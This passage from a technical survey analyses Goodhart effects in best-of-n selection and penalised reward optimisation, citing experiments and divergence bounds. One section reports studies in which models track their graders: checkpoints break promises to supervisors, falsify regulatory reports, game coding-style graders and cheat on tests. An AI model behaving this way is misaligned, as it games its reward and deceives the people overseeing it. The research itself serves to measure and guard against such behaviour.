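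For profit, nobody seems to have measured whether the error or the true value has the heavier tail, and the answer probably depends on the business. A venture fund's best investments may return far more than any bookkeeping error could. In a trading firm, hidden losses can be as large as the visible gains, and an agent that takes on hidden risk can produce both at once. The prediction is therefore plausible for some agents, but a firm would have to audit its most profitable runs to test it. Many other agent tasks, such as fixing a bug so that the tests pass, have rewards with an upper limit, so the prediction doesn't apply to them.

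### The same ranking on another scale

Any strictly increasing function of the score keeps the ranking but can change the tail. Exponentiating normal scores gives lognormal ones, which are heavy-tailed, and taking logarithms reverses this. The standard model of human preferences allows either form. If r is a reward model's score and w = e^r, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

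w_A / (w_A + w_B)

which is the same prediction as before. A developer who stores w instead of r has a heavy-tailed reward model that agrees with the light-tailed one about every comparison.

In Zhou's toxicity scores, the estimated tail index varied with both the threshold and the scale. For the model Mistral-Nemo, it was 1.21 above the 95th percentile and −1.01 above the 99th. A negative index indicates an upper limit. The scores were probabilities, and many were close to 1. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, the index above the 99th percentile was −0.18. Zhou calls the tails on the log-odds scale the true ones. The fitted curves match the data better on that scale, but it is still one choice of scale among others.

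Applying an increasing function to the scores doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks. In the earlier example of right and wrong answers with normal noise, the best of 1,000 is right 97% of the time. Exponentiating the scores makes the wrong answers' scores heavy-tailed but leaves that figure unchanged. The theorems about heavy-tailed error don't apply on the new scale, because they assume that error is independent of value, and right answers' scores are now more spread out than wrong answers' scores. For best-of-n, the tail of the error is therefore informative only on a scale where error is independent of value. The calibration curve avoids this problem because it uses only ranks.

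A KL-penalised optimum does depend on the scale, because it multiplies each answer's probability by e^(U/β). With β = 2, an answer that scores 3 gains a factor of e, or 2.7, over one that scores 1. If the developer cubes the scores, they become 27 and 1, and the factor is e^13, or about 440,000. With normal scores an optimum exists for every β, while with their exponentials it exists for none. (Zhang and colleagues use powers of the score to create artificially heavy-tailed rewards for their training experiments.)

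Without ties, best-of-n gives the same distribution as KL-penalised optimisation of the score ln u, where u is the answer's rank on a scale from 0 to 1 and β is 1/(n − 1). Both have the density ratio n·u^(n−1). Because ln u never exceeds zero, best-of-n in effect caps every reward model's scores. A developer worried about heavy tails in KL-penalised training could also cap the scores by rewarding ranks, although Kwa and colleagues' warning about clipped profits would then apply.

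### How large a sample would rule out a bad tail

If a fraction p of answers is bad, a sample of N answers contains none with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/p. Finding no bad answers in a sample of 16,000 therefore implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 5,300 are bad. If bad answers always get the top score, this bound guarantees a failure rate below 1% only when selecting from pools of up to about 50 answers.

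A direct test of best-of-n requires no assumption about tails. A developer can draw 300 separate pools of n answers, each for a randomly chosen prompt, and check the 300 winners. If none is bad, the rate of bad winners is below 1% with 95% confidence.

| Candidates per pool | Answers to generate | Winners to check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 300 |
| 60,000 | 18 million | 300 |

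The test is practical for pools of 100 or 1,000 outputs. Its result applies only to the base model, scorer and kind of prompt tested. It puts an upper limit on how often the top-scoring output is bad, but not on how much harm a bad one does. Most scorers sometimes pick bad outputs, and developers using them need a larger sample to estimate how often this happens.

Sampling can't give similar assurance for a KL budget. In the earlier example, 0.15 nats was enough to raise a one-in-a-billion answer to 1% of the output. A developer would need to sample three billion answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one such answer beforehand.

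## Causal and adversarial effects: what changes when the generator adapts to the scorer

A developer can check 300 winners of best-of-n to estimate how often one scorer picks bad answers from one base model. The estimate stays valid as long as nobody changes the model, because best-of-n only changes how often users see each answer the model writes. Statistically, it conditions on a high score. An intervention, such as instructing the model to write the kind of answer that scores well, changes how the model produces answers, so measurements on the old answers may not apply to the new ones.

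*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Someone looking for rainy days in last year's records could pick the days when most people carried umbrellas, because rain makes people carry them. But carrying an umbrella on a dry day doesn't bring rain.

### Picking long answers, asking for them and training on them

Suppose an answer's value is its informativeness, and its length (on a suitable scale, with the average at zero) is its informativeness plus its padding. Informativeness and padding vary independently, like value and noise in the earlier bell-curve example.

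A program that picks the longest of 100 answers gets one with a length of about 3.5 and an average value of 1.8. If the developer instead tells the model to write every answer at a length of 3.5, the model knows no more than before, so it pads. The average value is then 0. With the usual notation for an intervention, do(), the contrast is

E[V | length = 3.5] = 1.8, but E[V | do(length = 3.5)] = 0

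Picking by length also no longer works, because every answer now has the same length. If a different instruction instead added 3.5 units of padding to every answer, the longest of 100 would have a length of about 7 and still be worth 1.8, since the ranking wouldn't change. So an intervention can inflate the score without affecting selection, or it can destroy the information that selection relied on.

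Training the model on the selected answers could make the benefit of selection permanent, or it could teach the model only to pad. The selected answers contain, on average, 1.8 units of extra information and as much extra padding. If the model learned to reproduce both, its first attempts would be worth 1.8, but if it learned only to pad, they would be worth 0. Padding seems easier to learn, since a model can pad an answer on any subject but can add facts only where it knows them.

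*OpenThoughts* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. It compared ways of choosing among several answers to each problem. The shortest answer was typically more accurate than a random one and, for most models, than the longest. The paper suggests that a long answer may come from a model that is unsure or lost. If so, confusion causes both the length and the mistakes, and telling the model to be brief would not make it less confused.

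Training for length has gone badly. *Logic-RL* (2025) describes a model whose answers kept getting longer during training with no gain in accuracy or reward. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tested several ways of encouraging longer answers. Answers grew, but performance suffered in every variant except one that rewarded reasoning actions instead of length. More of the longer answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion, which may be part of the reason. None of these experiments tried picking long answers, asking for them and training for them on the same model and questions, so they don't directly measure the contrast in the example.

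### What turns on the definition

Unlike Manheim and Garrabrant, Gao and colleagues count some effects of pure selection as causal Goodhart, which they regard as a generalization of the regressional effect. In their length example, informativeness makes answers both longer and better, but selecting by a score that favors length does not yield better answers. In the numerical example above, selecting for length does yield better answers, because the long answers in the pool are more informative on average.

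Their example works if the common cause doesn't vary within the pool. Suppose a strong model wrote most of the long answers in the reward model's training data and a weak model wrote most of the short ones, so you could usually tell from an answer's length which model wrote it. When all 100 candidates come from one model, length no longer helps to identify the author, and a reward model that favors long answers adds noise to its scores. This fits Gao and colleagues' remark that ordinary noise is a special case of the causal effect.

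Demski and Garrabrant introduce causal Goodhart as selection for a proxy that breaks the proxy's connection with the goal, but then explain it as a failed intervention, so their wording allows both readings. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi ask a related question about learning in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, and conclude that ignoring the causal structure of a problem can make the proxy and the goal diverge.

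The definition of causal Goodhart doesn't change a best-of-n curve, but it affects what a developer should expect next. If "causal" covers every scorer that relies on a non-causal feature, then probably every reward model qualifies, including many worth using. If it requires an intervention, best-of-n from a fixed model can't produce causal Goodhart, and the danger begins when someone acts on which features score well. The narrower definition is more useful here because it identifies when tests on the old answers stop being reliable.

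### Measuring what a feature does to the score

Claims that reward models have a length bias often rest on comparing the average scores of long and short answers, which may also differ in other ways. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to make answers longer or shorter without changing anything else, but the rewrites also fixed typos and tidied the formatting. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each new version back towards the original length, and compared the scores of the two rewrites. Both have corrected typos, so the effects of the corrections cancel out. This works only if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score separately from length.

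Reber and colleagues tested the double-rewrite method by putting typos into film reviews that began with a vowel. The reward model penalises typos, but the first letter should not affect its score. The simple comparison and a single rewrite both showed an apparent effect of the first letter, which grew with the number of typos, while the double rewrite showed almost none. On leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of the simple comparison.

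Best-of-n will still select long answers if the scorer responds to features that tend to accompany length, such as detail. A simple comparison among answers to the same prompt predicts this correctly. The double rewrite instead estimates how much the score would rise if a generator started making its answers longer.

Neither method measures whether the longer answers are better. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, added human judgments to the double rewrite. For each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they took 100 questions and produced pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people compared each pair, as did four open reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

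The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. The language model judges preferred the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. Across the five features, adding more of the feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. This is causal Goodhart in the narrow sense, since the rewriting raised the scores without making people like the answers more.

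Jargon illustrates the difference between selecting answers and rewriting them. In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. People liked jargon less when the researchers had added it. Bharadwaj and colleagues think the jargon may have been more noticeable in isolation. Jargon in ordinary answers may also tend to come with expertise, which a rewrite doesn't add.

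### A scorer for a fixed pool and a scorer for a generator that adapts

With a fixed pool, a scorer should use every feature that predicts value, whether or not the feature causes it. In the numerical example, length is the only clue to value, and a scorer that ignored it would lose the whole gain of 1.8. A generator that adapts can supply the length without the information, so a scorer for its answers should rely on features that are hard to fake. *CoLD* (2025) moves toward this by estimating how much of a reward model's score for each step of a mathematical solution comes from length alone, then subtracting that part.

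Correcting one feature can shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model on a reward model's scores, minus a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, with four training runs at each penalty strength, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

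Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a tester can't tell from scores on a fixed test set whether a bias was removed or moved elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer in the set. This is because the trained model may write answers that the set doesn't represent. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to rule out that the bias had moved. The problem is more manageable for best-of-n, because all its winners come from the base model and a developer can check a sample of them. Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-n as one way to test a corrected scorer.

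### Errors that flatter the scorer by accident or by design

A large pool of answers to a hard question will contain some mistakes that happen to score highly, such as a wrong proof written in a confident tone. Best-of-n tends to pick them. The model would have made these mistakes just as often with a different scorer, because it was not responding to the scorer when it wrote them. The incorrect solutions that Cobbe and colleagues' verifier rated highly in 2021 were of this kind.

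If a generator models its scorer, changing the scorer changes the generator's errors, and this affects which remedies work. Suppose two scorers each wrongly accept 1% of bad answers, and their mistakes are independent. In a fixed pool, both accept only one bad answer in 10,000. A generator that models both scorers can target those answers, and the second scorer then adds much less protection.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that a rich enough search space is bound to contain elements that implement adversarial strategies. This is plausible for the space of all possible texts, but best-of-n makes such a text at most n times as likely as it is under the base model, so the risk depends on how often the base model produces one.

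They also suggest that the four effects tend to appear in this order as optimisation increases: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. This order is a poor guide to best-of-n, because drawing more candidates can strengthen the regressional and extremal effects but doesn't make selection an intervention or adapt the generator to the scorer.

Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to manipulate a scorer, but warned that their fitted curves might not hold if more capable models learned to do so.

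### Models that track their graders

By 2026 there was direct evidence that some models adjust their behavior to the scorer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied how far a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is an automated process that scores the model's outputs. A model that serves its users and a model that pursues high grades behave identically when the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what users want.

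The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards, for example, single quotation marks in code, and users who prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If each copy then tends to write in the style its own grader rewards, the model is following the grader rather than the users. The documents described both preferences because a model told only the grader's might infer that users share it. Putting the preferences in the prompt was unreliable because models sometimes recognise this as a test.

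To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favored the grader.

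They then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to follow the grader increased during the run, while preferences among the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uneven on some other sets.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

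| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one. Someone who tested only that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. The gap was also large for the late checkpoint and small for the early one in a second task, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

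Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. The training raised gpt-oss-120b's average gap in favor of the grader's style from 33 to 86 percentage points, but raised the gap for Kimi K2.5, another open model, only from 2 to 15. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the blog post on the study, notes that these results match Redwood's view of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

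The paper cites related reports about other models. Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. The evaluator METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

We can therefore no longer safely assume, as Gao and colleagues could in 2022, that the generator ignores its scorer. The o3 results are limited because the checkpoints lacked safety training and the experiments measured how far the model follows its grader, not how well it can fool one.

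These effects still matter for best-of-n, because a model can learn to track graders during training and keep doing so after its weights are fixed. Suppose each attempt has a 9% chance of breaking the promise, and the scorer ranks every completed task above every honest failure. Best-of-10 then returns a broken promise 1 − 0.91^10 = 61% of the time. If the chance per attempt is 87%, it does so almost every time. The n-fold bound offers little protection against behavior this common.

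Demski and Garrabrant point out that an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating the proxy. If a model can recognise tests, a calibration curve from the test could therefore look fine but fail to describe the answers that users get.

### From plain sampling to training on winners

Some extensions of best-of-n keep the weights fixed but apply the score to partial answers. In score-guided tree search, a program scores several continuations of a partial answer, keeps the best and lets the base model continue from there. If it picks the best of 10 continuations at each of six steps, it generates as much text as best-of-10, but the selection can have a far greater effect.

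| Method | Text generated, in complete answers | Largest possible increase in an answer's probability | Maximum KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 10 times | 1.4 nats |
| Best of 10 at each of six steps | 10 | 1 million times | 8.4 nats |
| Best-of-1,000,000 | 1 million | 1 million times | 12.8 nats |

For example, an answer might require one particular choice at each of six steps, and the base model might make that choice one time in ten. The base model then writes the whole answer once in a million attempts, and best-of-10 has at most a 0.001% chance of finding it. A tree search that samples ten options at each step, with a scorer that always favors the required choice, has a 65% chance of getting each step right and a 7.6% chance of finding the whole answer. The search is as effective at finding an answer that exploits the scorer as it is at finding a correct proof,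 as long as each step towards the answer scores well.

Tree search therefore makes extremal failures easier to reach. It also requires the scorer to judge unfinished text, which may be unlike its training data. Tree search is still inference-time selection, because the base model writes every continuation without seeing any scores. It adds no causal or adversarial effect of its own. Gao and colleagues left beam search, a related method, to future work.

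In iterative rewriting, the model gets its previous answer back and writes a new version. If it sees only that answer and a general request to improve it, the process differs from plain sampling but is also fixed, so a developer can test it in the same way. If the model also sees the scores or the scorer's comments, it can add whatever the scorer praised. Although the weights are still fixed, this is an intervention as well as selection, so causal effects become possible. The feedback also shows a model that tracks graders what to aim for.

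The blog post on the o3 study gives a simple example of a model using such information. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model answered 4. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Training on winners changes the model's weights, so it is not inference-time selection, although a single round may closely resemble best-of-n. If the model imitated the winners exactly, six rounds of best-of-10 could make an answer up to a million times as likely. Real training has no such limit, because the model generalises from the winners and may write answers that were in none of the pools. It can also settle on a formula that scores well, as one of Raychev and colleagues' story-writing models did with its opening line.

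Even with plain best-of-n, the pool of candidate answers isn't fixed if the model draws on material that other people can change. A company that wants its product recommended, for example, can see which answers are selected and revise its web pages accordingly. Earlier tests of the selected answers may then no longer apply, even though the developer still only samples answers and picks the highest-scoring one.

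## Trials of other limits on selection

A KL budget fails under heavy tails because even an enormous density ratio has a modest logarithm. The natural repair is to average the ratio itself, or a power of it. If w is the density ratio of an answer, the chi-squared divergence is

χ²(P‖Q) = E_Q[(w − 1)²] = E_P[w] − 1

and the Rényi divergence of order α, for any α above 1, is

D_α(P‖Q) = ln( E_Q[w^α] ) / (α − 1)

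At order 2 the Rényi divergence equals ln(1 + χ²), so a limit on one is a limit on the other. Near order 1 it approaches the KL divergence, and at very high orders it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. (Huang and colleagues put a factor of 1/2 in front of the chi-squared divergence, which the figures below leave out.)

Raising the probability of an event from q to p takes a chi-squared divergence of at least (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). Raising a one-in-a-billion probability to 1% therefore takes a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, but a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. When there are no ties, best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 4.3 for ten candidates and 499 for 1,000. A chi-squared limit of 499 keeps the probability of the one-in-a-billion event below 0.08%, whereas a KL limit that just permits best-of-1,000 lets it reach 32%.

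### A bound on the expected error

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_P[X] − E_Q[X] ≤ √( χ² × Var(X) )

where Var(X) is the variance of the error among the base model's answers. Huang and colleagues base their guarantee on an inequality of this kind. The error can have a heavy tail, provided its variance is finite, and it can depend on the true value. Because the score is the sum of value and error, the true value must rise by at least the rise in the score minus this bound. Suppose the error has a variance of 4, and selection raises the average score by 1.5 at a chi-squared divergence of 0.25. The average error then rises by at most 1, so the average true value rises by at least 0.5.

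Suppose the share of scores above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed with a variance of 0.75. If 1% of outputs are drawn from those scoring above 1,000, the average score rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 100,000. Drawing one output in 100,000 from those scoring above a million raises the average by the same amount, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 100 million. At a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, no distribution can raise the average by more than 0.09.

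The 1/t² tail from the earlier examples is just too heavy for a chi-squared limit, because its variance is infinite. In principle, any positive chi-squared budget then permits any average score. In practice this would be hard to exploit, because at a budget of 0.01, raising the average by 1 requires scores above 10^22. A Rényi limit of higher order does bound the average error for this tail. By Hölder's inequality, a limit of order α is enough whenever the average of |X|^(α/(α−1)) is finite. At order 3 the exponent is 1.5, and the 1/t² tail meets this condition.

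The chi-squared penalty also changes which answers an optimiser favours. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With a chi-squared penalty the factor is

w = max(0, (U − λ)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If no score lies below the cutoff, the average true value changes by Cov(U, V)/β. It therefore rises whenever the score and the true value have a positive correlation, whatever their tails look like. (Laidlaw and colleagues also propose chi-squared penalties.) The condition is restrictive, though. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the strongest selection that satisfies it is exactly best-of-two. Stronger selection gives the lowest scores zero probability, and a positive correlation is then no longer enough.

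Limits like these can reduce regressional and extremal losses, because both come from favouring high scores too strongly. They help much less with causal and adversarial effects. Var(X) describes the error on the base model's current answers, so it goes out of date when a developer instructs the model to write differently or when the model adapts to its scorer. The limits also offer little protection against behaviour that is already common. If the model breaks a promise in 9% of attempts, a chi-squared budget equal to that of best-of-10 allows that share to reach 68%.

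### Training on deliberately heavy-tailed rewards

Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for Rényi limits that covers tails up to a stretched exponential with exponent θ. If K is the scale of the scores, the average score can rise by at most

K × ( 2^(1/θ) × (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2 )

where c depends only on α and θ. This rules out an unlimited score at a fixed budget, which is what KL allows. It is too loose to serve as an estimate, since it permits a rise of more than 2K even when the distribution hasn't changed at all. It also bounds the proxy score, so a developer who wants to protect the true value has to apply it to the error and needs to know the error's tail.

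They also derive the optimal distribution under a Rényi limit of order α. It discards answers that score below a threshold t and multiplies the probability of each remaining answer by a factor proportional to (U − t)^(1/(α−1)), where U is the answer's score. If t is zero and α is 2, the factor for an answer that scores 1,000,000 is 1,000 times the factor for one that scores 1,000. If α is 10, it is only about 2.2 times as large.

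To test this in training, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for conversation, then trained it by reinforcement learning on the scores of a proxy with 0.5 billion parameters. They made the tail heavy by raising the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. At power 8, a score of 1.5 becomes 26 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking stays the same. They compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, training for up to 1,500 steps. Every ten steps, they measured the gold score on 128 held-out prompts, using a Skywork reward model with 1.7 billion parameters as the gold model.

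With the KL penalty and heavy-tailed rewards, the proxy score generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the gold score rose and then collapsed. With the Rényi penalties, the gold score typically rose and levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the scores, instead of raising them to a power, produced the same pattern.

The comparison used a penalty coefficient of 1 in every run. Because the Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, the higher-order runs had a stricter penalty as well as a different one, and some of the benefit may come from models that moved less. A KL run with a larger coefficient would help separate the effect of a stricter penalty from the effect of a different divergence.

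In another experiment, the heavy tail came from an attack on the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,000 prompts to raise its score from a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. They gave the reward model Qwen's token IDs without converting them to its own, different vocabulary, and left out the prompt. High-scoring outputs of such an attack can be nonsense. As a check, they scored the decoded text with a separate OpenAssistant reward model. This second score rose and then fell with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4. A reward model scoring strange text without its prompt is a weak measure of true quality, so the experiment is better evidence about the tail of the scores, which the order-4 penalty visibly thinned.

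### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues apply the chi-squared penalty at inference time, with the weights fixed. Their method, inference-time pessimism, works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Choose a penalty strength β, and find the cutoff λ at which the factors max(0, (U − λ)/β) average 1 over the N answers.
3. Draw N fresh answers and go through them in order. Accept each with a probability equal to its factor divided by (R − λ)/β, where R is the highest possible score.
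4. Return the first accepted answer. If none passes, return one further answer without selection.

Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with R = 1 and β = 0.2. The cutoff is 1/3, and pessimistic selection accepts the answers with probabilities of 0, 10%, 40% and 70%, respectively. Best-of-4 always returns the answer that scores 0.8. At β = 0.05 the cutoff rises to 0.6, and pessimistic selection can also accept only that answer.

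The distribution this procedure approximates makes no answer more than 1 + R/β times as likely as the base model does. Drawing more answers improves the estimate of the cutoff and makes an acceptance more likely, but doesn't strengthen the selection. In best-of-n, by contrast, the number of candidates sets both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, simulating chi-squared selection takes on the order of ten draws, up to a logarithmic factor, while the same procedure for the KL-penalised optimum can take about 22,000.

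The guarantee uses the coverage coefficient C and the reward model's mean squared error ε². Once N is somewhat larger than R/β, the regret is at most a constant times

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

In the earlier example with C = 100 and ε = 0.001, the best β is 0.0001. Leaving out constants, this gives a bound of 0.03, compared with about 0.17 for best-of-n at its best n. The developer has to know C and ε to choose β well, and misjudging β by a factor of ten in either direction raises the bound to 0.11. Reaching the guarantee takes around 160,000 samples. Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic", but accuracy that starts above the guaranteed level can still fall as far as that level as N grows.

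The table compares the two methods on the mathematics tasks described earlier, as changes in accuracy relative to a single answer.

| Base model, task and reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MATH, OASST | −20% | +10% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K, OASST | −12% | +4% |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K, OASST | −4% | +5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH, ArmoRM | +22% | +27% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH, Llama-RM | +133% | +130% |
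| Mistral-7B, GSM8K, ArmoRM | +64% | +53% |

With the weak OASST scorer, pessimistic selection turned losses into small gains. With better scorers, most differences were within the noise, but in the last row pessimistic selection clearly reduced the gain, by about a sixth. The comparison gives pessimistic selection an advantage, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best β they tried but kept n fixed at 8,192 for best-of-n. When they tuned n as well, the two methods performed similarly, as their theory predicts for right-or-wrong answers.

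### Softer selection

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, study a simpler change to the rule. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(bU). At b = 0 this is a random choice, and as b grows it becomes best-of-n. They first convert the scores to ranks between 0 and 1, and prove that the KL divergence is then at most

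ln( n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−b)) )

which never exceeds b. With 256 candidates and b = 2, the limit is 2.0 nats, compared with 4.5 for ordinary best-of-256.

As the pool grows, the density ratio at rank u approaches b·e^(bu)/(e^b − 1), which is never much more than b. At b = 10 the largest ratio is 10 and the average rank of the chosen answer is 0.90, almost the same as for best-of-10. Soft selection from a huge pool therefore gives roughly the same result as picking the best answer from a small pool, but requires generating far more answers. With the earlier scorer, which ranks the one answer in 1,000 that is a disaster above every ordinary answer, soft selection at b = 10 from a huge pool has an expected value of −9.1, the same as best-of-10. That is far better than the −632 of best-of-1,000, but still worse than not selecting.

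Khalaf and colleagues used this similarity to design Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates, one plus a Poisson variable, and returns the highest-scoring one. When scores are ranks, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score. It therefore gives nearly the KL-penalised optimum without the huge pool of candidates.

Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret of both rules. As the pool grows, the bound for best-of-n comes to depend on the largest error on any answer. The bound for soft best-of-n uses a milder average of the errors instead, but adds a term ln(C)/b, where 1/C is the probability that the base model writes one of the very best answers. This term remains even if the proxy is perfect, in which case best-of-n has the better bound. Both bounds also multiply the error by √C, so if the base model writes the best answers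 once in a billion attempts, the bounds guarantee nothing for almost any realistic error.

In one experiment, a small OLMo model answered prompts from AttaQ, which is designed to expose unsafe behaviour, and a language model judged how harmless the chosen answers were. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline. Both effects were small, since all harmlessness scores with that reward model stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52.

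Softening reduces both regressional and extremal losses because it weakens selection regardless of why the top scores are wrong. For the same reason, it makes less use of a good scorer. With a perfect scorer, the answer chosen by best-of-256 has an average rank of 0.996, and softening at b = 10 lowers that to about 0.90.

### Tuning against a sample of true values

Choosing b or n requires some information about the true value. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which uses a one-time sample of answers with both proxy scores and true values. The developer converts the proxy scores to ranks and solves for the setting at which the expected true value stops changing. For soft best-of-n in a large pool, this happens when rank and true value have zero covariance among the selected answers. If better-ranked answers still tend to have higher true values, b should be increased, and if they tend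 to have lower ones, it should be decreased.

They tested it on 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt, using a proxy deliberately built to produce an extremal failure. The proxy equalled the true reward except at the top of the range, where higher proxy scores meant lower true reward. When this reversal affected the top 5% of scores, tuned soft best-of-n had about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more candidates. With learned proxies, tuning brought all three rules (best-of-n, soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson) to about their peak values.

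When the proxy is good, the best setting is a strong one, so HedgeTune has no downside apart from the need for labels and any sampling error. It relies on the true value having a single turning point, which Khalaf and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish in general. Even with a single turning point, the solution can be the worst setting if the true value falls and then rises. A developer should therefore compare the expected value at the solution with the value at both ends of the range.

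### Adapting to the shape of the scores

Best-of-Tails, by Hsu and colleagues, is meant to avoid the need for labels by choosing the penalty separately for each prompt. It uses the Tsallis divergence, (E_Q[w^α] − 1)/(α − 1), which becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and the chi-squared divergence at α = 2. The method estimates how heavy the tail of the prompt's scores is, and moves α towards 2 for a heavy tail and towards 1 for a light one.

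Hsu and colleagues call the tail of the scores heavy when many scores lie near the maximum. The term usually means that rare scores lie far beyond the rest, so the theorems about heavy-tailed error don't apply here. The scores lie between 0 and 1, and the paper assumes that the share of answers within a distance g of the maximum is g^(1/κ), so a larger κ means a heavier tail. At κ = 10, 79% of answers score above 0.9, compared with only one in ten billion at κ = 0.1.

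The estimate also uses only the scores, and the spread of the scores didn't predict failure in Gui and colleagues' trials. In their main experiments, Hsu and colleagues set α to 1.5 for the prompt with the median tail, so half of the prompts got an α above 1.5 whether the reward model was good or bad.

The selection formula also has a problem. At α = 2, it multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to 1 + U/λ, where λ is now the penalty strength. Unlike the optimum that Zhang and colleagues derive, the formula has no cutoff that adjusts to the scores. If the scores average 0.5, no answer can become more than twice as likely, however weak the penalty. At its most cautious setting, Best-of-Tails is therefore much more cautious than Huang and colleagues' method with a small β.

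Hsu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three base models, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. They report that it was more accurate than pessimistic selection and avoided the declines in accuracy seen with best-of-n. A rule between two extremes can produce both results without detecting anything about the errors, so a fixed α of 1.5 would be a useful comparison.

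### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The methods so far treat answers with equal scores alike. *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar, to target extremal failures directly. A small network is trained to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base model. Its errors tend to be larger on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from each answer's score and returns the answer with the highest adjusted score.

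The developer needs access to the reward model's internals and a supply of typical prompts, and needs correct answers only to tune the size of the penalty. The paper trained the network only on GSM8K questions, then tested it with OASST as the reward model. Each cell shows the peak accuracy and the accuracy at 512 candidates.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
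| Score and familiarity | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

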